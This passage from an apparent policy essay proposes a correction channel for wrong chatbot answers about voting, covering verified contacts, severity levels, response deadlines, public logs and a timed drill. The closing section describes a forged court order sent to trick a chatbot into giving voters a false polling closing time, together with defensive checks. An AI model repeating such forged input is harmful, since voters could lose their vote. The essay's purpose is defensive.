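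Under the letter's proposal, chatbots would also stop answering questions about how, when and where to vote, and would instead send people to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources. Like any block, this would remove accurate answers along with wrong ones. None of the three proposals includes a deadline for companies to correct errors.

### Who can report, and who answers

The specification below combines parts of the three working systems and the proposals with lessons from past corrections. No company or law has adopted it as a whole.

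A standing correction channel starts with a list of verified contacts. Each state election office would register its own staff and its counties' clerks, with a phone number that the AI company has tested. OpenAI's portal for governments already verifies official accounts, but it has no category for a wrong answer. Contact lists can go out of date, as Brazil's did when its court kept emailing an address that nobody at Telegram read. Someone would therefore have to test every number before each election. That is a lot of work for more than 10,000 jurisdictions, though state offices could share it.

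Medical charities and other experts could register too, but only for subjects in which the company has accepted their expertise. The company would read reports from registered groups and experts sooner, but it would still use the evidence and the criteria for judging requests to decide whether to accept a correction.

The company also needs a desk staffed by people who can change the product without waiting for a meeting. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so five is a realistic minimum allowing for holidays. That is a trivial cost for OpenAI or Google. Protect Democracy's *The Shortlist* (2024) asked companies to staff their election teams from six months before the 2024 election until Inauguration Day. Night shifts make sense for a much shorter period, perhaps from the start of early voting until officials certify the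 results.

A ten-person firm with a voting assistant built on someone else's model could not afford five people to staff a correction channel. The EU already exempts small platforms, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, from its trusted flagger rules. Small deployers could get a similar exemption if they provided one emergency phone number and a switch that replaces voting answers with a link to the election office. The objection to any exemption is that a voter misled by a small firm's assistant loses their vote just as a voter misled by a large firm's assistant does.

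Many election offices are tiny, and a clerk with two staff won't run thirty test conversations in the week before an election. Unknown reporters need thorough evidence to be believed, but a verified contact shouldn't have to supply it. When a registered clerk cites the statute, the company can run the tests itself in minutes. The form could then ask for just four things, as drug regulators do: the question, the wrong answer, the right answer and the official source. A clerk without time to fill it in could phone the state office and ask it to send the report.

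### Severity and response times

The desk has to decide what to handle first. Three levels would probably be enough:

- **Level 1:** the error could cost someone a vote, their health or a legal right, and they couldn't easily get it back.
- **Level 2:** the error could cause a serious problem that people would have time to fix.
- **Level 3:** the error would mostly waste people's time, like a broken link.

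A desk with forty reports has to decide which to handle first, and severity is a reasonable basis for that. Silvanovich argues against using severity to set disclosure deadlines, because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is a good argument about software, but a wrong voting answer can do harm without an attacker. A more likely problem is that every office will rate the error it reports as Level 1. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally lets the software's maintainer decide when the two sides disagree about severity. An AI company rating its own errors has more reason to play them down, so it should have to explain its ratings.

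Response times should depend on when the fact matters. For most errors, that is when the wrong answer starts to harm people or, if that point has passed, the last moment when the right answer can still help. The company could get a tenth of the remaining time, up to one day, to put a stopgap in place, and half of the remaining time, up to 30 days, to give the right answer. These fractions are a judgement, and companies and election offices could adjust them after practice runs.

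| Error | Time left when reported | Stopgap within | Right answer within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's old witness rule, between elections | Several months | 1 day | 30 days |
| Nevada's registration deadline, reported 14 September, harmful from 7 October | 23 days | 1 day | 11.5 days |
| Arizona's signature deadline, reported at 9 am on Thursday 5 November, with the office open until 5 pm on Sunday | 80 hours | 8 hours | 40 hours |
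| Extended polling hours, reported at 3:50 pm, polls closing at 9 pm | 5 hours 10 minutes | 31 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |

Under this rule, Arizona voters would have the right answer by 1 am on Saturday. But staff would sometimes have to work at night, and changes made in a hurry can break other answers. For short deadlines, the desk should therefore use only changes it can undo quickly, such as a new source or a temporary instruction in the system prompt.

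While the desk checks a claim, it needs a low-risk stopgap, usually a link to the responsible office or advice that holds under either version of the rule. Companies already have the tools for this, including the banners and blocks they use for elections. Someone could file false reports just to make a chatbot less useful, so each stopgap should cover one fact in one place and expire after a few hours unless someone renews it.

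### Telling other companies and reporting back

Correcting a model or its sources isn't enough if other firms use them, because those firms must also adopt the correction. Willis (2025) describes the same problem in software, an "upstream patch gap" in which a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that use its component in their products haven't added it yet. Project Zero responded by announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw, without giving the details.

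Because the correct closing time is public, an AI developer could send the correction to every firm that uses its model for voting questions, and to its competitors, perhaps as a FLARE-AI file. CERT/CC already does something similar for software flaws, and often notifies even companies whose products don't have the flaw. But a mistaken correction could spread to every chatbot within minutes. Each notice should therefore name the official who confirmed it and include the court order or statute, so that each company that receives it can check it too.

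The company should then reply to the clerk with test results showing how many wordings it tried, in which products and languages, and how many answers were wrong before and after the correction. OpenAI promises a response through its government portal, but no company appears to promise results like these. Companies may object that the figures could end up in a lawsuit. The office can't tell whether the company chose easy questions, so it should still test a few of its own.

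Disputes about whether an error has been fixed can take a lot of time. Project Zero used to negotiate with software makers over what counted as fixed, but Silvanovich says this is becoming unmanageable as the number of reports grows. The team will now publish on schedule regardless. A correction channel could similarly show the latest test result instead of waiting for both sides to agree that the case is closed.

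That result belongs in a public log, along with who asked for the change, what they wanted the chatbot to tell people, what source they cited, and what the company did and when. The log can be as simple as Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a table of reference numbers, companies, products, report dates and deadlines that the team plans to update weekly. For AI answers, a log would also let outsiders see when a government made an improper request.

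Companies will understandably dislike a public log of errors, because a company that made reporting easy would list more errors than one that ignored everybody. Publishing how long corrections took would help, but a company with no channel might still look better to a careless reader. The log should name offices rather than individual clerks, because election workers already receive threats.

### Appeals and rehearsals

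If the company rejects an office's correction, the office should be able to ask someone outside the desk to review the decision. Anyone who thinks the company was wrong to accept a correction, such as a voting rights group that reads the court order differently, should be able to do the same. If the two sides still disagree, the log can include statements from both, as CERT/CC's notices do. Appeals take staff time and would often be too slow for Election Day, but they could settle a recurring dispute before the next election.

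The company should also be able to remove a registered contact who repeatedly sends false or political requests. Under EU law, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, trusted flaggers can respond before a regulator revokes their status, and a clerk should have the same chance before being removed. The state office should also be able to appeal, because a private company that can cut off an election office has a lot of power over it.

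Finally, the company and a few counties should rehearse, perhaps in spring and again a month before a general election. A rehearsal might take half a day, which is a lot for a two-person office, so counties could take turns. Rehearsals have to use an invented county in a test version of the product so that the public doesn't receive a practice message as real, as happened in 2018 when a drill in Hawaii led to a false missile warning.

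### A drill: the court extends voting

In the earlier example, a county's voting machines fail on Election Day and a judge keeps the polls open until 9 pm instead of 8. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 questions an hour about when the polls close there. The timetable below shows a correction channel working well in this case.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:40 pm | The judge signs the order. |
| 3:50 | The clerk phones the desk and sends the order. The desk rates the case Level 1, with a stopgap due by 4:21 and the right answer by 6:25. |
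| 3:55 | The desk calls the clerk's registered number to confirm the request. The line is busy, so it tries the state election office. |
| 4:10 | The stopgap goes live. The chatbot tells people in this county that officials may have extended voting, that they should be in line by 8 pm to be safe, and where to find the county's page. |
| 4:25 | The state office confirms the order. The desk reads it for exceptions. |
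| 4:40 | The desk adds the new closing time to a test version, for this county only, with an expiry time of 9 pm. |
| 5:00 | Of 60 test wordings, 57 get the right answer. Three that name a town but not the county still get 8 pm. |
| 5:15 | All 60 wordings pass, and questions about neighbouring counties still get 8 pm. The correction goes live. |
| 5:20 | The desk sends the clerk the results, notifies other companies and adds the case to the log. |

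About 30 people, those who ask between 3:40 and 4:10, are told the old closing time as if it were certain. Without a correction, about 320 people would be told it by 9 pm. The call to the state office takes longer than any other step before the stopgap, so the desk should have two registered numbers for each county, including at least one that voters don't also call.

The wording of the 5:15 correction matters as much as its speed. It should include the provisional-ballot rule for anyone who joins the line after 8 pm. It should still advise voters to arrive by 8 if possible, because a higher court could cancel the extension.

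Suppose one does, at 7:05 pm. The clerk calls at 7:08, 52 minutes before 8, so the stopgap is due in about five minutes and the full correction in 26. By 7:13 the chatbot is again telling everyone to be in line by 8. But roughly 120 people have asked it since 5:15, and some may be planning to vote at 8:30.

The company could send those people a notification, if its app allows that, but some will have asked without an account, so the county still needs local radio, text messages and signs. The earlier advice to arrive by 8, which takes the company only one sentence to give, probably protects more of these voters than any correction after 7:05 could.

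A small firm's voting assistant will probably do worse. If the firm's only emergency contact is driving home when the 5:20 notice arrives, the assistant might give the old closing time for another two hours. The firm could avoid this by deciding before Election Day to have the assistant answer questions about closing times only with a link to the county's page.

### A forged court order

Now suppose that at 5:30 pm the desk receives a second, forged order to keep the polls in a neighbouring county open until 10 pm. The sender has copied the real order, changed the county, and used an email address one letter different from the real clerk's. If the chatbot repeated the false closing time, voters could arrive at 9:30 pm to find the doors locked.

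The desk shouldn't change the closing time. It should call the neighbouring county at its registered number, not the one in the email, and look for the order on the court's website. It should make these checks even when the email address is correct, because someone may have broken into the clerk's account. If the clerk says at 5:40 that they didn't send the order, the desk can warn the other companies, the state office and the police by 5:45, and log the attempt.

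During those ten minutes the chatbot can keep telling people to vote by 8 pm, which is safe whether the order is real or forged, so the desk can choose a first response before it knows which. A forged notice of an earlier closing time would be harder to handle, since telling everyone to come by 6 could discourage people who can't leave work until 7.

An attacker might also forge orders just to trigger the stopgap. Fifty forged orders for fifty counties could lead a chatbot to tell voters across a state that their polling hours are in doubt, even if the desk rejected every order within the hour. The desk should therefore mention a possible change only after a registered contact has phoned it in or confirmed it, and until then add only a link to the county's page. The drawback is that on a day when every phone line is busy, a real clerk who isn't on the list would have to wait, and so would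 the voters in that county.
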